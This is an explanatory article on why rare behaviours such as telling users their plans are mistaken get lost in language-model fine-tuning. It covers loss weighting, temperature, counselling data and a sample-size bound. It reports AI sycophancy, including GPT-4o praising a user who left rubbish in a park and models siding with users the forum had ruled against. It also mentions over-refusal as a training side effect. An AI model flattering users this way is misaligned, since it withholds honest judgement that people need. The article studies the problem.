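# Rare behaviours in fine-tuning data: what upweighting and synthetic examples do to a language model

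## Why a rare behaviour can disappear in fine-tuning

Developers turn a language model into a chatbot partly by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on example conversations until it answers roughly as the examples do. This works well for behaviour that is common in the examples, but the model may barely learn behaviour that appears in only a few of them. Some of this rare behaviour matters a great deal, such as telling a user that a plan looks unwise. The two main remedies are to make the rare examples count for more in training and to write more of them.

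*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes a small example of a behaviour that goes missing. On r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge something they did, a poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then in wide use, answered that the poster was not at fault and that the intention to clean up was "commendable". A human on the forum answered that the park deliberately had no bins, because they attract vermin and visitors should take their rubbish home.

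The human confronted the user. From here on, "confronting" means telling a user, unasked or under pressure, that their belief, plan or account looks wrong or incomplete. GPT-4o's reply is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or praises the user beyond what the facts support.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from the same forum in which the forum had ruled against the writer. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The human rate was 0% because the researchers chose only posts with that verdict. On general advice questions, which they did not select by verdict, the models still endorsed the user's action at a rate 48% higher than humans did. The human answers came from top-voted Reddit comments and professional columnists, and Cheng, Lee and colleagues warn in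 their 2025 preprint of the same title that these answers probably reflect American norms.

Newer models are still sometimes sycophantic. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations sampled in March and April 2026, and in 25% of those about relationships. An automatic classifier identified these cases using a different definition of sycophancy, so the difference between 51% and 9% is not evidence of a trend.

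### What fine-tuning optimises

A pretrained language model is a neural network trained on a vast body of text to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. It can continue a recipe or a Reddit argument, but it doesn't reliably answer as an assistant. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company turns a pretrained model into ChatGPT by applying supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a broad set of ideal responses written by humans or existing models, and then running reinforcement learning.

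SFT keeps the prediction task and narrows the text. Each example pairs a prompt with a response, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make that response more probable. The quantity to minimise is the loss, which Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, write as the average negative log-probability of the observed tokens:

L = −(1/N) Σ log q(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

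Here N is the number of response tokens in the data and q is the model's probability for each token. A token with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and one with probability 0.05 adds 3.0.

The loss is an average over tokens, so each example's weight is its share of the tokens. If 20 of 1,000 responses confront the user and all responses are equally long, those 20 supply 2% of the tokens. If they are half as long as the rest, they supply about 1%. An improbable response changes the parameters more than one the model already predicts, which partly offsets the small share early in training, but this effect shrinks as the model learns.

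Suppose the model makes one yes-or-no choice, whether to confront the user. If a fraction f of the examples confront the user and the model does so with probability q, the average loss is −f log q − (1 − f) log(1 − q), which is lowest when q equals f. So in principle, SFT moves the model towards the rate in the data, whether it starts above or below that rate, and does not push a rare behaviour to zero.

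The outcome also depends on the model's prior, which is how likely it already is to act in a given way before fine-tuning. *Overcoming Prior Barriers* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats pretraining as giving unequal support to competing ways of responding. In this account, a weakly supported way of responding starts at a disadvantage, and the paper's theory bounds the number of examples needed to overcome it.

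Developers want fine-tuning to produce a disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, measured as a rate. Measuring it requires someone to sort replies. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) uses four codes: the adviser challenges the user's action, affirms it explicitly, affirms it implicitly (for example, by building advice on it), or stays neutral. Implicit affirmation is easy to overlook because a reply can offer only practical tips and still leave a bad plan unchallenged.

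### Three kinds of rarity

Suppose that 1% of the responses in a dataset confront the user. Perhaps only 1% of the conversations call for it and the adviser does it every time, or perhaps half of them call for it and the adviser does it in 2% of those. A model that has learned to recognise these situations would tend to confront the user in all of them after training on the first dataset, but in only 2% of them after training on the second, so the two datasets present developers with different problems.

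**The situation is rare.** OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. In one of its examples, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, and the model replies that no aircraft can do that. A random sample of 100,000 messages would contain about ten with possible signs of psychosis or mania, far too few to cover the forms a delusion can take. Searching for more is difficult because a detector that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary messages would raise about a hundred false alarms for every real case. OpenAI compares this difficulty to testing for a rare disease. Relationship advice is less rare. Anthropic found that about 6% of Claude conversations seek personal guidance and 12% of those concern relationships,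 which is roughly 0.7% of all conversations. In these cases the data lacks coverage, meaning that it shows the wanted behaviour in too few situations. Upweighting the existing examples doesn't add situations, so the developer needs to find or write new ones.

**A behaviour can be rare because advisers seldom choose it, even when situations that suit it are common.** Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reports that Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations such as counselling and coaching. Its definition of pushback includes refusing a request, and most of the pushback concerned safety or policy, so confrontation over an ordinary bad plan was rarer still. The figure covers all such conversations, many of which presumably gave no cause for objection, so it doesn't show how often Claude pushed back when it had reason to. Human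 advisers confront people more often, but still in a minority of cases. Cheng, Yu and colleagues found that human answers to personal questions accepted the asker's framing 60% of the time, compared with 90% for the models. Data like this contains many moments that suit confrontation, but most of the responses to them show the opposite behaviour, so the developer has to change the balance by upweighting the minority, or by removing or rewriting some of the majority.

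Including rare examples in fine-tuning data can fail to help, even when the model has relevant knowledge from pretraining. In *Tuning Language Models for Robust Prediction of Diverse User Behaviors*, Meng, Ding and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict what smartphone users would do next. Of 37 activities, 16 made up over 97% of the data. The model predicted the other 21 with an accuracy of 0.29 after training on all the data, but 0.39 after training on only the 16 frequent activities. Leaving the rare examples out therefore worked better than including them at their natural rate. Part of this gap is expected from a well-calibrated model, because the test used equal numbers of each activity and a model that has learned how rare an activity is will seldom predict it. Predicting what people do is also quite different from a chatbot's own disposition.

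**The behaviour is absent from the data.** This can happen by accident. If an existing model writes the "ideal" responses and that model never contradicts anyone, neither do the examples. Upweighting then can't help, because there are no examples to upweight, and the loss is lowest when the model never confronts anyone. The pretrained model may still be able to confront, since it has presumably processed plenty of blunt forum replies. But nothing in the fine-tuning data draws on that ability, so someone has to write the missing examples or reward the behaviour in some other way.

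### How successful imitation can lose a minority behaviour

Even a model that learns the data perfectly may rarely show the behaviour in use. Suppose advisers in the transcripts confront the person in 20% of the moments when confrontation is appropriate, and a fine-tuned model matches them exactly. The model is calibrated, but it agrees with 80% of users who have a bad plan. Further training on the same transcripts won't make it confront users more often, because it already matches the advisers' rate.

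Sampling can also make a rare behaviour rarer. A chatbot writes its reply by drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Developers often adjust the draw with a setting called temperature (T), which raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the probabilities are squared before rescaling, which favours tokens that were already likely. If the choice to confront is treated as a single draw with a probability of 0.2, squaring turns 0.2 into 0.04 and 0.8 into 0.64, so the new probability of confronting is 0.04/0.68, or 5.9%. If the software always takes the most likely option, the probability is zero. If the transcripts had included confrontation in only 5% of suitable moments, a temperature of 0.5 would have left about 0.3%.

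Real replies run to many tokens, and replies showing the same behaviour can begin with different words. Low temperature favours the most common wording, which may not belong to the most common behaviour. Suppose confrontation's 20% is split evenly among four opening words, while all the agreeable replies begin with the same word. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one, which leaves confrontation with only 1.5%. If confrontation instead has one opening word at 20% and agreement has eight at 10% each, the same temperature raises confrontation to 33%, and always taking the most likely opening makes it certain. Where agreement has a stock phrase and objections vary with the case, as seems likely in advice, low temperature makes objections rarer.

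Skobelev and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned models become calibrated. They measured the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt coincide, which for a single choice is the sum of the squared probabilities. For the transcripts above, that is the same 0.68. They then divided the model's figure by the data's, so a ratio above 1 means that the model's responses vary too little. They fine-tuned four small models on answers to three large social surveys. Three of the four started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough data all four came close to 1. On programming solutions, some models started above 1 and others below, and both groups moved towards 1.

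Other researchers are less optimistic. Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, state that the usual loss often makes models concentrate on particular response patterns. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes the problem to small datasets, where training favours the few observed responses over other plausible ones. Skobelev and colleagues partly agree, since they also find that limited data can leave a model too uniform or too varied. Their proof concerns a model whose loss approaches the lowest attainable. Data on a rare behaviour is limited, so a developer should not count on getting even the 20%.

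### Rewards, remedies and side effects

SFT is rarely the last stage of training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a reward signal scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This can make a behaviour more frequent than it is in any transcript, if the model produces it at least occasionally and the reward favours it. In preference training, a person or another model picks the better of two responses. Developers then either fit a reward to those choices and use it for reinforcement learning, or train the model directly on the pairs.

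If the judges prefer agreement, preference training makes confrontation even rarer. In the standard analysis, which Skobelev and colleagues summarise, the ideal result multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is its reward and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. If a model initially confronts 20% of the time and agreeable replies earn a reward higher by β, confrontation falls to 8.4%. Participants in experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues rated sycophantic replies as better in quality. OpenAI believes that a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped make GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic in April 2025, in an update that it withdrew within days.

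Upweighting makes some training examples count for more, either by multiplying their loss or by repeating them. It takes little work, but it requires real examples of the behaviour, and it also gives more weight to anything odd about those few examples.

Synthetic data is training text generated by a model or from a template, rather than taken from real conversations. It can supply situations and behaviours that those conversations lack, though the model trained on it may also pick up the generator's habits.

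Upweighting and synthetic examples can both change a model's behaviour where the wanted behaviour is not called for, or change traits that nobody meant to train. A chatbot trained to confront users might object to sound plans, refuse harmless requests (over-refusal), or turn colder in conversations that have nothing to do with advice. Even small side effects matter when the wanted behaviour is rarely called for, because they can affect all the other conversations. Suppose 50 of 1,000 conversations call for confrontation, and training raises the rate of confrontation from 20% to 80% in those 50 and from 1% to 5% in the other 950. The chatbot now confronts 30 more users who needed it, and 38 more who did not.

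## Counselling transcripts: how seldom helpers challenge the people they help

Where researchers have sorted helpers' utterances in counselling transcripts by type, outright disagreement makes up less than 1% of them. A developer who wants a chatbot to confront its users may therefore find few examples there, even though clients often bring beliefs and plans worth questioning and most of the helpers have some training.

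### Counting confrontations

Li, Ma and colleagues (2023) provide the most detailed count in *Understanding Client Reactions in Online Mental Health Counseling*. They built a free Mandarin text-counselling service and collected 2,382 sessions between 40 professional counsellors and 808 clients. Trained annotators labelled the sentences in 520 of those sessions, choosing among twelve counsellor strategies and a category for everything else. One strategy, Confrontation, is pointing out a client's maladaptive beliefs, or contradictions that the client hasn't noticed or doesn't want to change. Annotators used it for 141 of 29,399 labels (0.48%), or about once every four sessions. Confrontations were slightly longer than other utterances, so they made up about 0.6% of the counsellors' text.

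A developer has to find those few examples before upweighting them, and finding them is difficult. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on their labels, and it recognised only 22% of the confrontations in sessions it wasn't trained on. The classifier was a small model of an older generation, and current models may well do better.

Therapists who write to their patients seem to confront them even less. In *What therapists do during guidance in individually tailored internet-based cognitive behavioral therapy*, Aminoff, Bielinski and colleagues (2025) coded 1,055 messages from six therapists to 62 people with depressive symptoms. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) teaches people to examine and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The coders used "confronting" for any message that expressed another opinion or disagreed with the participant, even one as mild as "As a first exercise, that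 seems too difficult." They found it 7 times among 5,858 behaviours, or 0.12%. The therapists were psychology students in their final term, and about a quarter of what they did was administrative, which left less room for disagreement. *Behind the Scenes of Online Therapeutic Feedback in Blended Therapy for Depression*, which covers 1,825 behaviours in similar written feedback, also lists confronting among the behaviours that therapists never or rarely used.

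Challenges are more common if gentler moves count. Li and colleagues group Confrontation under the heading Challenging with three other strategies, which are offering a new explanation of the client's behaviour, inviting the client to take another perspective, and inviting them to explore new actions. Together the four received 17.7% of the labels. The share was higher in *Empathy, Challenge, and Psychophysiological Activation in Therapist–Client Interaction*, where coders judged 239 of 694 "formulations" (34%) in 24 sessions of psychodynamic therapy to be challenging. A formulation is a statement in which the therapist puts the client's experience into words, and it counted as challenging if, for example, it described an emotion as stronger than the client had. By this definition, a therapist who answers "I was annoyed" with "you were furious" has challenged the client, even though this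 hardly tells the client that they are wrong.

The coders did not mark the moments that called for confrontation, so none of these figures measures how often helpers confronted someone when there was reason to. If 1% of the counsellors' sentences in Li and colleagues' data came at such moments, the counsellors confronted the client about half the time; if 10% did, about 5% of the time.

### Collections with no code for it

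Several well-known collections can't be used even to count how often helpers challenge people. ESConv, a set of emotional-support conversations, sorts what supporters do into eight classes, such as questions, affirmation and suggestions, but has no class for disagreement. *CounselPlex* (2026), which presents a spoken counselling model, applies these classes to conversations from ESConv and a related dataset. Questions account for 21.9% of the human supporters' strategies, affirmation 17.3% and reflection of feelings 17.0%.

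In the same comparison, Moshi, a general speech model, used affirmation 54.0% of the time. Fine-tuning lowered another model's rate from 37.1% to 23.8%, much closer to the human rate. Questions mostly replaced the lost affirmation, rising from 16.7% to 32.9%. Fine-tuning on data of this kind can therefore make a model reassure people less often without making it more likely to disagree with them.

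AnnoMI is a standard collection for motivational interviewing, a counselling style that tries to draw out a client's own reasons for changing, for instance to drink less. *VERVE* (2023) reports that AnnoMI contains 133 transcribed demonstrations. According to *PhilHumans* (2024), these came from professionally produced training videos, and therapists labelled the utterances. *Rethinking the Alignment of Psychotherapy Dialogue Generation with Motivational Interviewing Strategies* (2024) lists the main therapist codes as question, reflection and "therapist input", which covers everything else. These codes would therefore not distinguish a blunt contradiction from an encouragement such as "Okay. Keep going."

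*Steering the Compass* (2026) introduces a more recent CBT collection with eight strategy codes. The closest to confrontation is cognitive reframing, where the counsellor helps the client spot distortions in their own thinking. Reframing can include confrontation, but a counsellor can also do it entirely through questions.

Confrontations recorded under a detailed coding scheme can still lose their separate label when researchers prepare the data for a classifier. *Multi-label Multi-task Deep Learning for Behavioral Coding* (2018) draws on more than 1,700 motivational interviewing sessions, coded with a manual that has 19 therapist behaviours. The researchers merged the rarest behaviours into composite groups and kept six separate, and confronting is not one of the six. Merging is sensible when some classes have few examples, but a developer can't then use the merged labels to pick out confrontations.

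### Rare situations, and agreement outside counselling

Clinical studies also tend to exclude the people in the most serious trouble. The trial behind Aminoff and colleagues' messages did not admit anyone with a psychotic disorder or at risk of suicide. There are good ethical reasons for this, but it means the transcripts don't cover the situations where a wrong reply could do the most harm.

These situations do occur in general chatbot use, but rarely. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that, in a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Signs of attachment appeared in 0.03% of messages. The shares of users are larger than the shares of messages because someone in crisis also sends many ordinary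 messages.

Ordinary online conversation is far more plentiful than counselling, but it has its own bias. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) labelled 2,000 Reddit threads, with added chatbot replies, for offensiveness and for whether each reply agreed with earlier comments. Human replies agreed with 42% of the offensive comments but only 13% of the inoffensive ones. Chatbots such as DialoGPT, which Microsoft had trained on Reddit conversations, learned the pattern and were about twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with an inoffensive one. Perhaps people who object to an offensive remark tend to scroll past it, so most replies come from people who approve. On r/AmITheAsshole, by contrast, posters ask for a verdict and readers often give a harsh one. How often people disagree in the data therefore depends heavily on which conversations the developer collects.

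DialoGPT had none of the later training that today's assistants receive, so these numbers are weak evidence of how a current chatbot would respond to an offensive remark. It is still relevant that a model trained to imitate replies learns from the people who chose to reply.

### Language models in the counsellor's chair

Chiu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists*, compared human therapists with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2, all now long superseded. Each model played a therapist using motivational interviewing. In one set-up, it wrote a single reply within a real session, and in the other, it held a whole conversation with a simulated client. The human baseline came from 259 sessions that earlier researchers had labelled as high or low quality.

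A GPT-based classifier then sorted the therapists' utterances into 13 behaviours. Six are reflections (on needs, emotions, values, consequences, conflicts and strengths) and three are questions. The rest are problem-solving, planning, normalising (telling clients that their reactions are common) and psychoeducation (explaining psychological facts). Again, no category covers confrontation. The classifier's average F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, was only 57.7%.

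The models differed most from human therapists in how often they gave advice. GPT-4 offered problem-solving 31.9 percentage points more often than the average human therapist, and the smallest Llama model 8.5 points more often. In the human sessions, frequent problem-solving was a mark of low quality, and all four models did it more often than even the low-quality therapists. However, the models also reflected more on clients' needs and strengths than those therapists. Chiu and colleagues suggest that preference training may cause the extra problem-solving, because it rewards models for helping users to solve their tasks.

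*Therapy as an NLP Task* (Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues, 2024) later found something similar with a different therapy. It compared a prompted language model with peer counsellors, trained volunteers who offer single CBT sessions online. Seven peer counsellors refined the model's instructions over 18 months. The researchers then took the client's lines from 27 published human sessions and had the model write the counsellor's side, and three clinical psychologists evaluated the results. The model kept more closely to CBT technique, but it also lectured, imposed solutions, and often failed to tell important disclosures from trivial ones. The human counsellors were better at picking up subtle cues but drifted into small talk. Since the clients were talking to humans, the study can't show how they would have reacted to the model.

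Advice that builds on a bad plan implicitly affirms the plan, so giving a lot of advice can still be sycophantic. Neither of the counselling comparisons measured this implicit affirmation.

Models can be too agreeable even when their task is to question what someone thinks. In *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a GPT-4 chatbot for a part of CBT in which the client tests a distressing thought against the evidence. Nineteen young adults held 95 conversations with it, and four mental health professionals read the logs. They praised its Socratic questions and its adherence to the procedure, but found that it was excessively positive, gave misplaced praise, and asked leading questions that put it in a position of authority. The team had excluded people with severe symptoms, so these problems arose in comparatively easy cases.

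### Training on therapy sessions

Tahir (2025), in *The Thinking Therapist*, tested whether fine-tuning on a small set of good sessions would work better than prompting, which leaves a model's weights unchanged. Mistral-Large wrote both sides of 100 synthetic sessions of acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to relate differently to painful thoughts instead of trying to remove them. Tahir kept the 50 sessions with the best combined scores for empathy and fidelity to the method, and used the resulting 1,250 prompt-response pairs to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a much smaller model that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions.

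One version received ordinary SFT. Another received a preference method called ORPO, which adds a second term to the SFT loss:

L = L_SFT − λ log σ(log [odds(preferred) / odds(rejected)])

The odds of a response are P/(1 − P), where P is the model's length-adjusted probability for it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and λ sets the weight of the new term. Before it is multiplied by λ, the new term is 0.69 when the preferred and rejected responses are equally likely, and 0.11 when the preferred response has nine times the odds of the rejected one. The new term therefore makes a particular rejected response less likely relative to the preferred one, which SFT alone does not do.

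Each version then held 150 sessions with simulated patients, and a fine-tuned copy of Mistral-Large graded them. On fidelity to the therapy, the original Llama model scored 26.3, the SFT version 22.1 and the ORPO version 29.5. The three ranked in the same order on empathy. Writing out its reasoning before each reply raised the SFT version's fidelity score to 24.8, still below the original's, and barely changed the ORPO version's. So training the model to imitate 50 good transcripts made it worse at the therapy they demonstrated. Tahir thinks the SFT version copied the surface content of the examples instead of the therapeutic process.

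The comparison favours ORPO in one respect, because ORPO's training data included rejected responses that SFT did not use. All the participants except Tahir were language models. Neither scale measures whether the therapist disagreed with the patient. Selecting transcripts partly for empathy may have removed some that contained such disagreement.

Reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour further, but only in ways the judge can score. Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, rewarded a model for CBT skills in conversations with simulated patients and penalised it for unsafe replies. Expert ratings of its skills rose from 0.10 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward covered only nine of the eleven skills on the standard rating scale, because the researchers left out the two on which human experts agreed too little. One of these was guided discovery, where the therapist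 uses questions to lead clients to examine their own beliefs. It is probably the skill closest to a gentle challenge, and expert agreement on it was 0.23, where 1 would be perfect.

SonderMind, an American mental health company, claims to have used real sessions to train a model that disagrees with users. In *Toward Clinically Grounded LLMs* (2026), its engineers Akele Reed and Anne Clarke describe a pipeline that removes identifying details and then reduces each session to its "therapeutic dynamics", meaning the structure of the exchange, the technique in use and the form of the clinician's response. They fine-tune small add-on modules for an existing model on this data, then have a frontier model judge the tuned model's conversations with a simulated user. They want to prevent failures such as a chatbot warmly agreeing when a user calls an ex a narcissist. They report that the tuned model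 behaves measurably more like clinicians and that it "pushes back" instead of agreeing to keep users engaged.

The post includes no figures and no example of the model pushing back, so this remains a company's claim about its own product. It is also unclear where the disagreement would come from. Stripping a session down to its clinical moves raises the share of each remaining move, but not by much. Removing every "mm-hm" and everything outside the twelve strategies from Li and colleagues' data would raise Confrontation from 0.48% to 0.63%, and the broader group of challenging strategies from 17.7% to 23.3%. A model trained on such data might therefore learn to offer other perspectives fairly often, which is perhaps what SonderMind means by pushing back.

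### Whether a chatbot should confront people at all

Helpers may confront people so rarely because they are good at their work. Motivational interviewing rests on the idea that people who feel pushed will defend what they are doing. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) lists nine behaviours as consistent with the method, including affirming, reflecting and advising with permission, but confronting is not on the list. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026) grades models with the method's standard scoring manual, under which confrontation counts against the therapist, so a model trained to confront users would lose marks.

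Other coding schemes treat open disagreement as a mistake. *Understanding How and When Therapists Misstep* covers 391 sessions in youth mental health services, in which coders found 979 missteps. They classed 152 of these, about 0.9% of everything the therapists did, as arguing or displaying doubt or disbelief. A developer who collected those moments as examples of healthy confrontation would be training the model on what the coders considered errors.

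Li and colleagues' data partly supports both sides. Clients reacted negatively after 4.77% of challenging utterances, compared with 2.87% of supportive ones, and clients who defended their original view during a session rated it lower. But clients were also more likely to reflect further on their own thinking after a challenge, and this reflection was the behaviour that best predicted a good rating. Counsellors challenged more as a session went on, and a client who had taken one challenge well was more likely to take the next one well. These are correlations, and counsellors presumably chose moments when they expected the client to listen. If so, much of the skill is in the timing, which training on confrontations extracted from the sessions would not teach.

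It is also unclear how far a counsellor's restraint suits a chatbot. A counsellor with 50 minutes can let a doubtful claim pass and return to it later. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to send an angry resignation letter may send it after one reply. Counselling clients usually come to work on themselves, while many chatbot users just want to know whether they are right.

Some critics argue that a chatbot should not imitate therapists at all. They think an AI should tell users when it believes they are mistaken. In their view, training it to steer people gently towards its own conclusion while hiding its disagreement would teach it to manipulate them, and the same model may also be used to help a scientist judge a hypothesis. Others reply that therapists often ask open questions sincerely, with no particular answer in mind. They also expect a model to learn fairly easily to be gentle with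 someone in distress and blunt with someone who asks for criticism.

An open question is an honest way to find out more when the model has not yet reached a judgement, and the counselling data contains many good examples. But if the model has already concluded that the user is about to act on a mistake, asking a string of questions instead of saying so withholds something the user would want to know. Counselling transcripts contain very few examples of a counsellor stating such a judgement outright, and in some of those the counsellor did so by mistake.

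## How many examples it takes to overturn a strong prior

Counselling transcripts contain very few confrontations, so a developer training on them needs to know how many are enough to overturn the model's prior. In *Overcoming Prior Barriers*, Wang and colleagues derive a bound that answers a more general version of this question. In their theory, whether the prior is overturned depends on the number of examples that carry relevant evidence, and hardly at all on the amount of neutral data around them. Experiments on real models match this prediction in some settings and contradict it in others.

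### Fine-tuning as weighing evidence

Wang and colleagues treat a pretrained model as a mixture of "concepts". A concept, written θ, is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to every prompt. For a chatbot that gives advice, one concept might be "agree with the user's plan" and another "object if the plan is bad". Pretraining gives each concept some initial support, π(θ). SFT then multiplies this support by the probability that the concept assigns to each response in the data:

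support for θ after SFT ∝ π(θ) × P(y₁ | x₁, θ) × … × P(yₙ | xₙ, θ)

The x's are prompts and the y's are the responses shown. This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update probabilities on evidence. It raises the probability of concepts that make the responses probable and lowers that of the others, and the tuned model answers according to the new mixture of concepts.

The concept that the developer wants is the target. Its prior barrier, B, compares it with its best-supported competitor before fine-tuning:

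B = log [π(strongest competitor) / π(target)]

The barrier, B, is the natural logarithm of the strongest competitor's support divided by the target's. A concept counts as a competitor only if it differs from the target by at least a chosen distance. If the strongest competitor has 1,000 times the target's support, B is 6.9. If no competitor has more support than the target, B is zero or negative and there is no barrier. A competitor with a large lead stays ahead when the data contains little relevant evidence, which would fit Anthropic's suggestion that Claude sometimes reverts to its pretraining prior.

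The other central quantity is the distinguishing evidence, ε. For each competitor, Wang and colleagues take the log of the ratio of a response's probability under the target to its probability under the competitor, and average this over the prompts in the data and the responses the target would give. ε is the lowest of these averages, so it depends on the competitor hardest to tell apart from the target. If ε is 0.5, a typical example multiplies the target's support relative to that competitor by about 1.65.

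If ε is zero, no amount of data is enough. Suppose every example shows the model objecting to a bad plan. "Object to every plan" predicts these responses just as well as "object if the plan is bad", so the data can't distinguish the two rules. The data also needs some examples in which a user has a sound plan and the model agrees.

### The bound

Wang and colleagues prove that the following number of examples is sufficient when the target faces a barrier:

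n ≥ (8/ε) × (B + log(1/(mδ)))

The developer chooses δ, the share of support that may remain on competitors after fine-tuning. The quantity m is the total prior support in a small neighbourhood of the target, divided by the support at the target. If all the concepts in that neighbourhood have equal support, m is the fraction of the concept space that the neighbourhood covers. When there is no barrier, B drops out of the formula.

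For example, suppose the support is 1,000 to 1 against the target, with ε = 0.5, m = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Then mδ is 0.005 and the formula gives 16 × (6.9 + 5.3), or about 195 examples. Without a barrier it gives about 85. Because the barrier enters as a logarithm, raising the odds to a million to 1 would increase the requirement only to about 306. Halving ε doubles the requirement, so in this theory weak evidence can add far more to the number of examples needed than a strong prior does.

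The proof also requires a separate minimum sample size, so that an unlucky sample doesn't point to the wrong concept:

n ≥ (8M²/ε²) × log(N/η)

M is the most that one example can favour one concept over another on the log scale, N is the number of small regions needed to cover all the competing concepts, and η is the accepted risk of an unlucky sample. With M = 1, N = 100 and η = 0.05, the minimum is about 243 examples, which applies because it is larger than the 195 from the main formula.

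Both formulas give a sufficient number of examples, but far fewer may be enough. If there were only two concepts, with the same odds and ε, the average evidence would cut the competitor's share to 5% after about 20 examples. The formula gives 195 because its guarantee has to hold against many competitors at once, so a developer can't conclude from it that 100 examples would fail.

### Neutral data and opposing data

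If only 0.5% of the corpus carries any evidence about the target, and the remaining examples are equally probable under every concept, the average ε falls from 0.5 to 0.0025. The result of the main formula then rises from 195 to about 39,000 examples, but only about 195 of these are informative, the same number as before.

Under Bayes' rule, a neutral example multiplies the support for every concept by the same factor, so the concepts' relative support does not change. Fine-tuning on 195 informative examples would therefore give the same result with or without 39,000 neutral ones added.

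The separate minimum seems to contradict this, because it contains ε squared. With the values above and N held fixed, it would rise from 243 to almost ten million examples, of which nearly 49,000 would be informative. The increase comes from Wang and colleagues' use of Hoeffding's inequality in their proof. The bound it gives depends on how much a single example could matter, even though most of these examples don't matter. Since neutral data has no effect on the Bayesian result, one can apply the theorem to the informative examples alone and recover the original minimum.

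The share of examples showing the target behaviour matters when the rest of the data shows the opposite. Wang and colleagues assume that every response in the dataset comes from the target concept, which is false of transcripts where advisers agreed when they should have objected. If advisers confront the person in only 200 of 1,000 suitable moments, and each response counts equally for or against the target, the responses against it outnumber those for it by 600. Collecting ten times as many transcripts of the same kind would increase that difference to 6,000.

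The share of informative examples also matters when training stops early, because the total is then fixed and only a larger share can raise their number. A developer limited to 10,000 examples gets 50 informative ones if their share is 0.5%, and 200 if it is 2%.

### Choosing examples by their barrier

Wang and colleagues use their theory to build PASS (Prior-barrier Aware SFT Instruction Selection), a method for selecting training data. PASS takes reference examples of tasks the model should do well, groups them by the similarity of the model's internal representations, and treats each group as a concept. It uses wrong answers to the same prompts as stand-ins for the competitors. A candidate training example counts as evidence for a concept if its representation is closer to the right answers than to the wrong ones.

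To estimate the barrier, B, the researchers have the untuned model answer the reference prompts and measure whether its answers resemble the wrong ones more than the right ones. Each concept then gets a weight proportional to exp(B)/γ, where γ measures how often the model's own answers come close to the right ones. PASS picks examples one at a time. It gives less and less credit to further evidence for the same concept, and it penalises near-duplicates and examples that favour wrong answers.

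Wang and colleagues selected 5,000 or 10,000 examples from a pool of 300,932 that they assembled from five open instruction datasets. They fine-tuned two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, on the selected examples and compared PASS with random selection and six other methods. The score is an average over five benchmarks, which test general knowledge, multi-step reasoning, mathematics, truthfulness, and question answering in several languages.

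| Model and examples | No fine-tuning | Random selection | Best of the six other methods | PASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 5,000 | 26.9 | 49.3 | 50.6 | 51.5 |
| Mistral-7B, 10,000 | 26.9 | 50.4 | 50.9 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 5,000 | 52.8 | 61.7 | 64.6 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 10,000 | 52.8 | 65.6 | 64.1 | 65.6 |

PASS comes first or joint first every time, but its leads are small and the paper gives no error bars. On Qwen2.5-7B with 10,000 examples, it only ties with random selection. The mathematics test has 200 questions, so if a model answers half of them correctly, one standard error is 3.5 points, enough to move the five-test average by 0.7 points.

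The evidence for the barrier itself is weaker still. When the researchers gave each of the five capabilities an equal share of the examples, scores fell by only 0.26 to 0.56 points. Doubling the penalty for near-duplicates had a larger effect, raising the score by 0.75 in the one setting where they tried it. PASS also uses similarities between representations instead of B and ε as the theory defines them, so the experiments don't test whether the bound predicts how many examples a model needs. They also use tasks with right answers, and a disposition such as confronting users may behave differently.

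### Number against share in trained models

Fine-tuning uses gradient descent rather than Bayesian updating. Each step adjusts parameters that the model uses for many purposes, so training on unrelated text can weaken something learned earlier. We therefore need experiments to tell whether overturning a strong prior depends on the number of contrary examples or on their share of the training data.

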